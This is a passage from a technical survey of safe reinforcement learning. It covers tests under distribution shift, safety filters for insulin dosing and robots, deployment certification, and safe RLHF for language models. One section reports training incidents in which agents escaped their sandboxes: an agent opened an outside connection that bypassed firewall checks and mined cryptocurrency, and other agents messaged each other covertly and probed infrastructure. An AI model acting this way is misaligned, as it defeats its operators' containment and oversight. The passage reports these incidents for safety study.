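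In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this procedure on a simulated delivery drone. They trained the drone on whole missions, then separately tested how well it flew around a tree as the wind increased.

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air, replacing the tree with a cluster of three cut the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s with obstacles like those in training. The evidence for that limit is weak. The flight paths they plotted come from 20 flights per setting, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres in flights that counted as successes, so the constraint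 needs to be measured separately from the success rate.

The tests varied wind and obstacles separately, so the results do not show what happens when the drone meets a cluster of trees in a strong wind. Testing every combination is rarely possible. The full list has eight factors, including blocked sensors and slow motors. With five levels for each factor, changing one at a time takes 33 settings, while testing every combination takes 390,625. A practical compromise is to test combinations of only the factors that mattered on their own, plus a random sample of the remaining combinations.

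### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

In the most thorough test of this kind for safe reinforcement learning, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents that advise a simulated diabetes patient on insulin doses and meals every five minutes. Patients differ in how fast they absorb food and how strongly they respond to insulin, and the agent cannot observe these differences directly.

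The study covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine groups, every algorithm trained on a single patient in one-day episodes. The researchers then tested each policy, without retraining, on nine other patients for seven days at a time. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

The researchers measured safety by time in range, which is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and by a risk index. The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises as glucose moves above or below that level. It reaches about 8 at either end of the range and about 18 at 54 mg/dL, where severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) begins. The researchers treated a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as meeting the safety requirement.

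| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
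| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both thresholds on the training patient, but none met either on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. PCPO never learned the task, so its results can't show whether it generalises. The results for training and unseen patients both come from seven-day episodes, so the length of the test does not explain the drop.

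The choice of algorithm mattered less than the change of patient. Five of the seven algorithms adjust a penalty weight during training, and CPO and CRPO do not, but both groups lost about ten points of time in range on average. On unseen patients, the best and worst of the seven differed by less than four points.

The published tables do not include everything the procedure above requires. They average the nine patients in each group, so they do not show whether a few patients did very badly or all of them did slightly worse. Nine patients is also a small sample. Even if a policy kept all nine safe, up to 28% of similar patients might still be unsafe with it, at 95% confidence. The tables also report clinical measures rather than the training cost, so they do not show directly whether the policies exceeded their cost budget.

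### Forecasting glucose before each action

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter to the trained policies. It works as follows at each five-minute step.

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter calls for rescue carbohydrates, for example 15 grams, and blocks insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the filter makes no forecast and leaves the decision largely to the policy.
3. If glucose is 80 mg/dL or higher, the filter takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
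4. It penalises any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, which is set somewhat below 180.
5. The policy draws its action from the adjusted probabilities. If no forecast is unsafe, the probabilities stay as they were.

The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned several typical glucose curves. For each patient, it finds the weighted mix of curves that best fits that patient's recent data. It can therefore adjust to a new patient without retraining if the recent data show how that patient differs. An unannounced meal or sudden stress can make the forecast wrong.

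The table shows how many percentage points the filter added to time in range.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, with pump | Type 2, without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

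The 13 to 14% gains that the paper highlights come from CPO and PPO-Lag for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where they reached 95% and 93% time in range. The same two algorithms gained 4 to 8 points for the other two types. Over all three types, the seven competent algorithms gained about 6 points on average. They had lost about 10 points on unseen patients, so the filter recovered roughly half of that loss. The filter helped PCPO little because it can only choose among actions the policy already proposes.

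For comparison, a simpler filter with fixed rules gives carbohydrates when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active. The table shows the rates of low and high glucose events for PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes.

| Filter | Low glucose | High glucose | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|
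| None | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| Fixed rules | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| Forecasts | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

Forecasting gives better overall control, but fixed rules prevent slightly more low-glucose events. The difference is larger for CPO (1.8% against 5.5%). A designer whose constraint covers only low glucose might therefore prefer the fixed rules. Neither filter would come close to meeting a 1% limit on low-glucose events.

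Forecasting took 33 to 41 times as long as running the policy alone. That may be acceptable with one decision every five minutes, but a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would need a much faster version.

### What the glucose filter does not guarantee

The penalties are finite, so the policy can still choose an action with an unsafe forecast. The filter subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of the action's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives 90% to an unsafe dose and 10% to a safe one. A penalty of 5 lowers the unsafe dose's probability to 5.7%, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.04%. If every possible action receives the same penalty, the penalties cancel and the filter has no effect. The rescue below 60 mg/dL also works by adjusting probabilities, so it makes carbohydrates much more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

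Kwon and colleagues turned off forecasting when glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where a further fall is most dangerous. They did this because small amounts of noise made the filter repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrates. Two other protections remain: the filter discourages larger insulin doses when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the simulator rejects any dose when glucose is below 70. Patients using a real treatment system without such a rejection rule would have less protection than the simulated patients had.

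The paper proves a safety theorem that depends on the accuracy of the forecasts. If the forecast overestimates glucose by at most 10 mg/dL with a given probability, any action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 with at least that probability. The margin of 10 mg/dL is the gap between the filter's threshold of 80 and the clinical limit of 70. The researchers set it at about twice the typical forecast error on held-out days, which was 4.4 mg/dL. In a further test on unseen data, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, and it exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. A margin of 10 is probably too small for those five groups. The theorem also covers only one decision over the length of its forecast, while a week contains 2,016 decisions.

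The main results assume that patients follow every recommendation the simulator accepts. When the simulated patients followed only 75% or 50% of them, control generally worsened, though the filtered policies still worked to some extent. Kwon and colleagues conclude that safe reinforcement learning needs safety checks at the time of use. Their results support this, but the checks need testing as much as the policy does.

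### Three methods for three kinds of shift

Other run-time methods make different assumptions about what may change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) assumes that gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction vary from episode to episode, and that the robot can infer their combined effect from its recent movements. The filter estimates this effect, then predicts the next state for several candidate actions. It measures how far each predicted state is from an unsafe one and subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors, so it becomes more cautious when its predictions get worse. It picks at random among the safest of the actions that pass, or takes the least unsafe action if none passes.

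The physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The tests used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. On four simulated tasks with two kinds of robot, the method combined a low cost rate with good reward, even though it had to infer the parameters and the competing algorithms were given the true values. The filter's full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps and lengthened run time by 5% to 45%.

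The accompanying theorem limits only the long-run share of unsafe steps. If a safe action is always available and prediction errors exceed their margin on 2% of steps, the rate set in the experiments, up to 2% of steps may be unsafe, or 20 in an episode of 1,000. The limit rises if the filter sometimes finds no safe action.

SCARED, the method of Moeini and colleagues, suits an agent that spends several episodes in the same unfamiliar place. The neural network's parameters stay fixed after training, but its input includes the record of all earlier episodes there, so the agent can avoid an obstacle it hit before. The stated goal is to keep the expected cost within the budget in every episode, which is the training-safety condition applied after release.

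In the simplest test, the agent moved on a grid of 81 squares with 25 obstacles and could see neither the obstacles nor the goal. Reward rose and cost fell over successive episodes, both here and with simulated robots. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget, and the agent explored more boldly when the budget was larger. Two methods that update their parameters in the new environment did not achieve this. But SCARED must incur costs to locate the obstacles, so it would be unsuitable where a single collision is unacceptable.

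*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) changed only the arrangement of obstacles for a four-legged robot. Before each command, a filter simulates the robot braking to a standstill and checks its distance to obstacles in 120 directions at 20 future moments. If the robot would have too little room, the filter makes the smallest correction to the command that satisfies its safety condition. The policy trains with the filter on, so it learns to leave room to stop.

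| Environment | SAFTER: failures | SEA-Nav (an earlier method): failures |
|---|---|---|
| More obstacles, similar rows | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Narrower passages | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| New shapes and sizes, tightest gaps | 38.6% | 100% |

A failure is a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. On two real courses, the robot succeeded in 22 and 23 of 30 trials. Each row of the table covers a single map, so its 500 episodes measure the failure rate on that map precisely but are little evidence about other maps that differ as much from training.

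Cinun and Hu also prove that their filter keeps the robot safe. The proof is compatible with the 38.6% failure rate because it applies to a simplified robot that starts in a recoverable state and corrects its motion continuously. The actual robot receives ten commands a second from its policy, and its sensors detect obstacles only as it approaches them. The failure rate on the hardest map fell to 20.6% when the training reward no longer penalised the policy for needing corrections.

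| Method | What may change | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shielding | Hidden physical properties | Recent movements that reveal the change, and earlier data for training the predictor |
| SCARED | Positions of goals and obstacles | Several episodes in the same place, and costs that the agent can observe |
| SAFTER | Arrangement of obstacles | A reliable model of braking, and stationary obstacles that the sensors can detect |

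A delivery robot might face all three kinds of change at once on an icy morning in a new city. None of these experiments tested such a combination, so the developer would have to test it.

### Searching for the boundary of safe operation

The last step of the test procedure is to find where a policy stops being safe. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) concentrates tests near this boundary, because most tests in a regular grid fall on conditions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. It uses the results to decide whether to release the policy.

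The developer first writes a "deployment contract" listing the probability of each operating condition, the largest acceptable failure probability (δ = 0.05), the statistical error (α = 0.1) and a conventional fallback controller. Each condition tested receives a score that combines the rate of constraint violations, the severity of the worst outcomes and the recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

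After each test, a statistical model estimates the score for every untested condition and the uncertainty of each estimate. The next test uses a condition that is likely to occur under the contract and whose estimated score is near 0.8 but still uncertain. The search needed 152 simulated runs on average, compared with 185 for an existing boundary-search method and 280 and 320 for two other certification methods.

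A neural network then predicts the policy's failure probability from the search results. To correct for the network's errors, Jang and colleagues compared its predictions with test results for 500 other policies and derived an allowance to add to each prediction. Suppose the allowance is 0.02. A policy with a predicted failure probability of 0.02 has an upper estimate of 0.04, which is within the limit, so the developer can release it. A prediction of 0.04 gives an upper estimate of 0.06, which is over the limit, so the system abstains and the conventional controller takes over. A prediction of 0.07 is over the limit even without the allowance, so the system rejects the policy.

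The *false-go rate* is the share of released policies that turn out to be unsafe. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the system had a false-go rate of 4.4% and reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. The best competing method had a false-go rate of 8.6% and reached a decision on 79.8%.

As with Haroon and Fleming's certificates, the formal guarantee limits a different quantity, the probability, over all policies, that a policy is both unsafe and released. If 8% of candidate policies were unsafe, releasing every candidate would satisfy a 10% limit. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the 500 used for calibration. A developer who picks the most promising of many candidates breaks this assumption.

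The contract may also be wrong. When real conditions differed from it by 10%, the false-go rate rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%, or nearly one released policy in five. Regular recalibration with new data lowered the rate at 30% to 9.2%. Even an accurate contract averages over conditions, so a released policy may fail every time in a condition that makes up less than 5% of operation. To meet the robustness requirement, the developer has to test such conditions separately or keep the policy from operating in them.

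## Meeting all three requirements in one project

When a project must meet all three requirements, a design choice that makes one easier to meet often makes another harder. The most important choice is where the agent learns.

| Where the agent learns | Training safety | Deployment safety | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulator | Violations harm nobody | Tests in the simulator cover only simulated conditions | Essential, because moving to the street is itself a shift |
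| On the real system | Applies from the first episode | Tests cover real conditions but are slow | Still needed for conditions that did not occur during learning |
| On the real system, continuing after release | Applies for as long as the system is in use | Each update needs a new certificate | Each update needs new tests across U |

If the delivery robot learns in a simulator, it can hit virtual pedestrians without hurting anyone. But U must then include the real street, which is why SPiDR adds a penalty for the simulator's errors. Learning on the real street removes the gap between simulator and street, but the company needs a safe baseline policy before the first trip, and a robot that learned in summer still has no experience of snow.

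### Learning that continues after release

A robot that keeps learning while in use has no last learning episode, so the training condition applies to every policy it runs. The bound on the total error grows with the number of updates, so it eventually exceeds any α unless the permitted error per update shrinks over time or the updates stop.

Each policy update also invalidates the deployment certificate. Suppose a company updates its policy weekly and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying at least one policy over a year. For δ = 0.01, each update then needs 692 test episodes without a violation, or about 36,000 a year. Monthly updates would need about 6,600 a year.

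*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids some of this retesting by certifying a region of policies in advance. An engineer first labels as unsafe every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then searches for a range around each parameter of a safe policy, such that every policy within these ranges prefers a safe action wherever an unsafe one exists. It checks this by bounding the neural network's outputs over all the ranges at once. When the agent later learns a new task, the method moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the edge.

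Every updated policy is then safe on the original task, but the certificate does not cover hazards that appear only in the new one. It also assumes that the agent always takes its preferred action. The labels do not allow for a small δ, so they would mark the tunnel at the gorge as unsafe because of its 0.5% accident rate. Anisimov and colleagues tested the method only in two small grid worlds. In those tests, agents trained with a common alternative, which only penalises changes to important parameters, lost the safe behaviour.

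### The effect of a safety filter on the final policy

A safety filter can protect people both during learning and in use. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved that such a filter need not reduce the final reward, although many researchers expect it to because it stops the agent from trying some actions. In their model, some states count as failures and the agent must avoid them forever with certainty, so there is no cost budget.

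In this model, a state is safe if some policy can avoid failure forever from there, and an action is safe if it is certain to lead to another safe state. A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- Every episode starts in a safe state.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.

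Under these assumptions, no failure occurs during training, whatever the learning algorithm. An algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, as long as its conditions on exploration and step size still hold. The best policy in the filtered environment, run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

A single decision illustrates the proof. Suppose the robot can wait at a junction for a reward of 1, creep forward for 3 or dash across for 10, and only dashing is unsafe. If the filter turns a dash into a wait, the three proposals earn 1, 3 and 1. The best of these is 3, which is also the reward of the best safe action. The proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), applies this reasoning to every state. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so the equations for the best achievable value are the same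 in both problems, and discounting ensures that they have only one solution. The filter has to be permissive because one that also blocked creeping forward would reduce the best reward to 1.

The theorem compares the filtered policy only with policies that never fail. At the gorge, a perfect filter would block every route except the detour, whereas a violation limit of 0.01 would also permit the tunnel in dry weather. If the tunnel earns more than the detour, the filter reduces reward. The theorem does not establish robustness either, because a filter designed for dry roads may misjudge braking distances on ice.

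Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They built two filters around a learned fallback policy. The rollout filter simulated taking each proposed action and then following the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop. The value filter used a neural network to estimate whether the situation was safe.

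Over five training runs per task, the rollout filter allowed no violations. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than both CPO and a standard algorithm that ended the episode after a violation. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the two unfiltered methods. The counts exclude violations during the fallback policy's training, which took two million simulated steps, compared with at most 150,000 for each task. A developer who trained the fallback on a real car would have to count those violations too.

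In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the theorem to two-player games in which both players act safely. They then trained four-legged robots for a simulated game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends. The table compares using a learned filter during training with adding the same filter only afterwards.

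| Training method | Filter in use? | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe episodes | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Episode ends at a violation | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
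| Lagrange multiplier | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter only after training usually improved safety, but in the attack-and-defence game it cut the win rates of these two methods by 22 and 14 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them often. Even the robots that trained with the filter violated a constraint in 10% to 12% of games, far above a limit of 1% (δ = 0.01). The filter was imperfect, and guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open problem.

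Another method, *FAITH* (2026), trains the filter and the task policy together, with no safety term in the task reward. It keeps old records of unsafe and near-unsafe steps so that the filter does not forget them as the policy changes. The filter cannot guarantee safety in the early episodes because it is still learning, so the method is better suited to a simulator.

### Action aliasing

Many filters replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the robot's speed limit near people is 1 metre per second, proposed speeds of 1.2, 2 and 5 metres per second all become 1 and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

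Aliasing weakens the learning signal. Suppose the best speed is 0.6, but the policy currently proposes 5. Changing the proposal to 4.9 or 5.1 leaves the executed speed at 1 and the reward unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the policy can remain stuck. Markgraf and colleagues proved that aliasing does not change the best achievable reward, so their analysis is compatible with the perfect-filter theorem. That theorem guarantees convergence only for algorithms whose own conditions still hold, so a practical algorithm may never find the optimum.

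They compared two ways of connecting the filter to the learning algorithm. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent learns its effect from experience. If it is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how the filter's output changes with each proposal. For a proposal of 5 metres per second, that change is exactly zero, so the signal always disappears. When the filter is part of the environment, errors in the agent's estimates of future reward can accidentally leave a usable slope.

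The results matched this analysis. With a deterministic policy, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on three of four simulated tasks, and several runs with the other design failed to converge. For one common family of algorithms with random policies, the two designs make identical updates.

The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1 and a filter that limits speed to 1 metre per second, the penalty is 16 for proposing 5 metres per second and 15.2 for proposing 4.9, so training favours lower speeds. The penalty is zero once the policy proposes safe speeds. The weight still needs tuning, because large weights greatly reduced performance on a pendulum task. With similar corrections, building the filter into the policy performed as well as or better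 than making it part of the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

### Removing the filter after training

A policy that trains behind a filter may never experience the consequences of its unsafe proposals. The robot proposes moving at 5 metres per second near people, but the filter has always limited it to 1. If the developer removes the filter to save computing time, the robot will move at 5.

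*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this effect on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The filter used a model of the drone to check that a safe path remained after each action. The table shows the average reward, out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | Penalty weight for corrections | Reward with filter | Reward without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
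| Without filter | None | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With filter | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| With filter | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With small penalties, the policy could barely fly without the filter. With a penalty weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the reward, but the policy still needed it to satisfy the constraints. Every policy in the experiment violated its constraints without the filter, and none did with it. The filter also reduced violations during training from 67–83% of steps to about 0.2%.

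Task performance was an equally poor guide to safety in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), where robots that had learned from demonstrations completed about 80% of their tasks with or without a filter. Without the filter, they spent 56% of the time in unsafe states and violated a constraint in every trial. Adding it eliminated the violations. This filter slowed the robot along its intended path when a person was near, which kept the robot in familiar situations. That may explain why adding the filter after training did not reduce success.

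*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to train a policy for use without its filter. Whenever the filter blocks an action, a simulator calculates how much more dangerous that action would have been than its replacement. The algorithm trains the policy to bring this difference, called the "imaginary cost", down to zero. In simulated navigation tasks, the resulting policies had almost no real cost without the filter. The method assumes a deterministic environment and an error-free simulator. After such training, a developer still has to certify the policy without the filter before removing it.

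### Learning from a safe guide

A developer can also split learning between a simulator and the real system, using the guide-and-student arrangement that Zubia and colleagues tested with disturbed actions. In an earlier version, *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) trained the guide in a simulator with costs but no reward for the eventual task, which may not yet exist. One guide can therefore support many later tasks, such as deliveries to different districts. A separate reward for distance moved encourages the guide to explore instead of standing still.

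While the student learns the real task, the guide again takes over after the first cost in an episode. The student also receives a bonus for actions the guide would be likely to take. A Lagrange multiplier sets the size of this bonus, so the student imitates the guide closely while its own cost is too high and concentrates on the task once it is safe.

In three simulated navigation tasks, the guide kept the average cost within budget throughout the student's training. The only other method to do so used an expert already trained on the target task, and its student did not become safe on its own. Gradually replacing the guide with the student on a fixed schedule exceeded the budget in the two harder tasks. A student that started from a pretrained policy could also become unsafe as it adapted to the new reward.

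The approach makes training safety easier to achieve but relies heavily on robustness. Its safety proof assumes that costs arise in the same way in the simulator and the real task, and that the simulator's budget is no higher than the real one. Zubia and colleagues used noisy guides to try to relax the assumption about costs. The guide also intervenes only after a cost has occurred. That may be acceptable when the cost is a second spent too close to a pedestrian, but at the gorge the first cost is the accident itself. SOOPER avoids this problem by checking the remaining budget before each action.

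### Counting violations over the whole project

The developer can add up the expected violations from every phase to decide where further effort would help most. Suppose a project has 1,000 learning episodes and 10,000 deployment episodes, with 95% of the deployment episodes in nominal conditions and 5% in shifted ones.

| Phase | Episodes | Violation probability | Expected violations | Share of total |
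|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 4% |
| In use, nominal conditions | 9,500 | 0.001 | 9.5 | 37% |
| In use, shifted conditions | 500 | 0.03 | 15 | 59% |
| Total | 11,000 | | 25.5 | 100% |

Halving the violation probability would prevent 7.5 violations in shifted conditions, 4.75 in nominal conditions and 0.5 during learning. If the three improvements take about the same effort, the developer should work on robustness first. The average violation probability over all episodes in use would not reveal this priority. That average is 0.00245, well within a limit of 0.01, even though the probability in shifted conditions is three times that limit.

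The priority depends on how common shifted conditions are. If they make up less than about 3.2% of use, more violations occur in nominal conditions than in shifted ones. Recording real conditions for a few months could therefore be more useful than another round of training. The company could also keep the robot in the depot when conditions look unusual. If it recognised half of the shifted episodes in advance, it would cancel 250 trips and prevent 7.5 violations.

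Training safety still matters, even though the figure for learning is small. If the agent violated its limit in 10% of learning episodes, learning would cause 100 violations, about four times as many as occur in all the episodes in use. Updates after release can also raise the total. An update that raised the nominal violation probability from 0.001 to 0.01 for 950 trips would add 8.6 violations, nearly as many as the original policy causes in all 9,500.

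The same calculation can show whether riskier learning is worthwhile. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 learning episodes in shifted conditions, each with a violation probability of 0.005, and this reduces the violation probability in those conditions during use from 0.03 to 0.01. On average, the extra episodes cause 5 violations and prevent 10 over 10,000 episodes in use. If there were fewer than 5,000 episodes in use, the extra learning would cause more violations than it prevented. The extra episodes must still meet the training requirement, and the people they put at risk may not be those who benefit later. If some violations do much more damage than others, the developer should compare expected damage instead of the number of violations.

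### Evidence for each requirement

A low total does not prove that the project meets any individual requirement. Each one needs its own evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence to prepare in advance | Evidence from episodes | What makes the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training safety | An upper limit on the baseline's expected cost that is below d, and checks of the assumptions behind the learning guarantee | Average cost at each stage of learning, with its uncertainty, and a record of every real violation, including any while a filter or guide was learning | A change to the learning algorithm, the filter or the environment |
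| Deployment safety | A frozen policy with its filter, and fixed values of d, δ, α and the number of tests | An upper confidence limit of at most δ on the violation probability, from fresh, independent episodes | Any change to the policy, the filter or the conditions of use |
| Robustness | A written definition of U, with measurements or engineering limits to support it | An upper confidence limit of at most d on expected cost in every environment in U, or in tested environments together with a proof that covers the rest | Conditions outside U, or any change to the policy or filter |
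| All three, if learning continues | A plan that divides α among all future updates | New evidence for each update, or a proof that the permitted updates preserve each requirement | An update outside the plan or the certified region |

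## Applying the requirements to language models

A language model writes text in small units called tokens. If we treat this as a constrained Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each new token is an action, and one response is usually one episode. If the model works as an agent that runs programs and calls online services, an episode is a whole task.

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Safe versions of RLHF add a *cost model*, which learns from people's judgements of harm.

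### Training on live systems

When a model generates text on an isolated server, a harmful answer reaches only the few people who rate it, so training safety matters little. It matters far more when the model can act on real computers or talk to real users.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident during the training of ROME, an AI agent for software work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept recurring. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection to an outside address that could let someone bypass the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. It had also used the training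 hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of any task it had been given.

The developers had relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. Their first warning came from the firewall rather than from the training curves. In response, they created training tasks with hidden security hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar behaviour in training runs that began in May and June 2026. Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline left messages for each other on a shared server and found a way onto the internet. Unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the infrastructure became more common during one run, and training reinforced the probing. The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face happened later, during evaluations.

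OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When a model above a certain capability level trains with tools, the company now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that takes one action per second could take 1,800 actions in that time. Monitoring and pausing limit how long a violation lasts, but they do not prevent the first one.

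### Safe exploration with human feedback

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developed a method that aims to keep every policy within budget throughout training. This includes the slightly altered policies that the algorithm runs only to collect feedback. In the notation used here, with a single constraint, their method maximises

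R(π) + η log(d − C(π)).

The second term, called a log barrier, falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the budget. Its gradient weights cost reduction by η/(d − C(π)). With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 when the expected cost is 1 below the budget and 10 when it is 0.01 below. Each update has three steps.

1. Evaluators judge whether individual responses are acceptable. The algorithm uses the share of positive answers to estimate how far the policy is below its budget, then subtracts an allowance for error.
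2. The algorithm makes small changes to the model's parameters in many random directions. For each change, the old and new models respond to the same prompt with the same random seed, and evaluators compare the responses for helpfulness and harm. The shared seed keeps the two responses identical until the models choose different tokens, which reduces noise.
3. The algorithm combines these comparisons into an update and limits its size, so that it uses at most half of the remaining gap to the budget.

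With probability at least 1 − α, every policy stays within budget. The proof assumes that the starting model meets every constraint with some margin and that the designer knows how sharply the expected cost can change with the parameters. It also assumes a known statistical relationship between the evaluators' answers and the true scores. Finally, it assumes that whenever the policy is close to some of its limits, a small change can move it away from all of those limits at once.

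Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by training an add-on with eight parameters. Over three runs, every policy stayed within its estimated limit, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A method with Lagrange multipliers reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies exceeded the limit.

The judgements came from simulated evaluators because the method needs so many judgements. With 1,024 responses, 512 pairs and 256 evaluators, each update used about 524,000 judgements, and a run of 300 updates used about 157 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical requirement is ε⁻⁸ + p⁵ε⁻⁷ judgements, where p is the number of parameters and ε is the target accuracy. For p = 8 and ε = 0.1, that is about 330 billion. The guarantee also covers only the average over prompts, so a policy within budget can still give some very harmful answers.

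### From average harm to individual answers

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trained separate reward and cost models and aimed to keep the cost at or below zero for every prompt and response. However, its algorithm used a Lagrange multiplier to constrain only the average cost. Unlike the costs defined earlier, the learned costs can be negative, so a very safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

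Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) called this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though one of the two answers is harmful.

RePO replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The two answers then have an average cost of 2.5, because the safe one no longer offsets the harmful one. The algorithm improves helpfulness for all answers and also reduces the cost of harmful ones, with a penalty weight that rises after violations and never falls. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF, both with a limit of zero.

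| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Harmful answers, according to the cost model | Harmful answers, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
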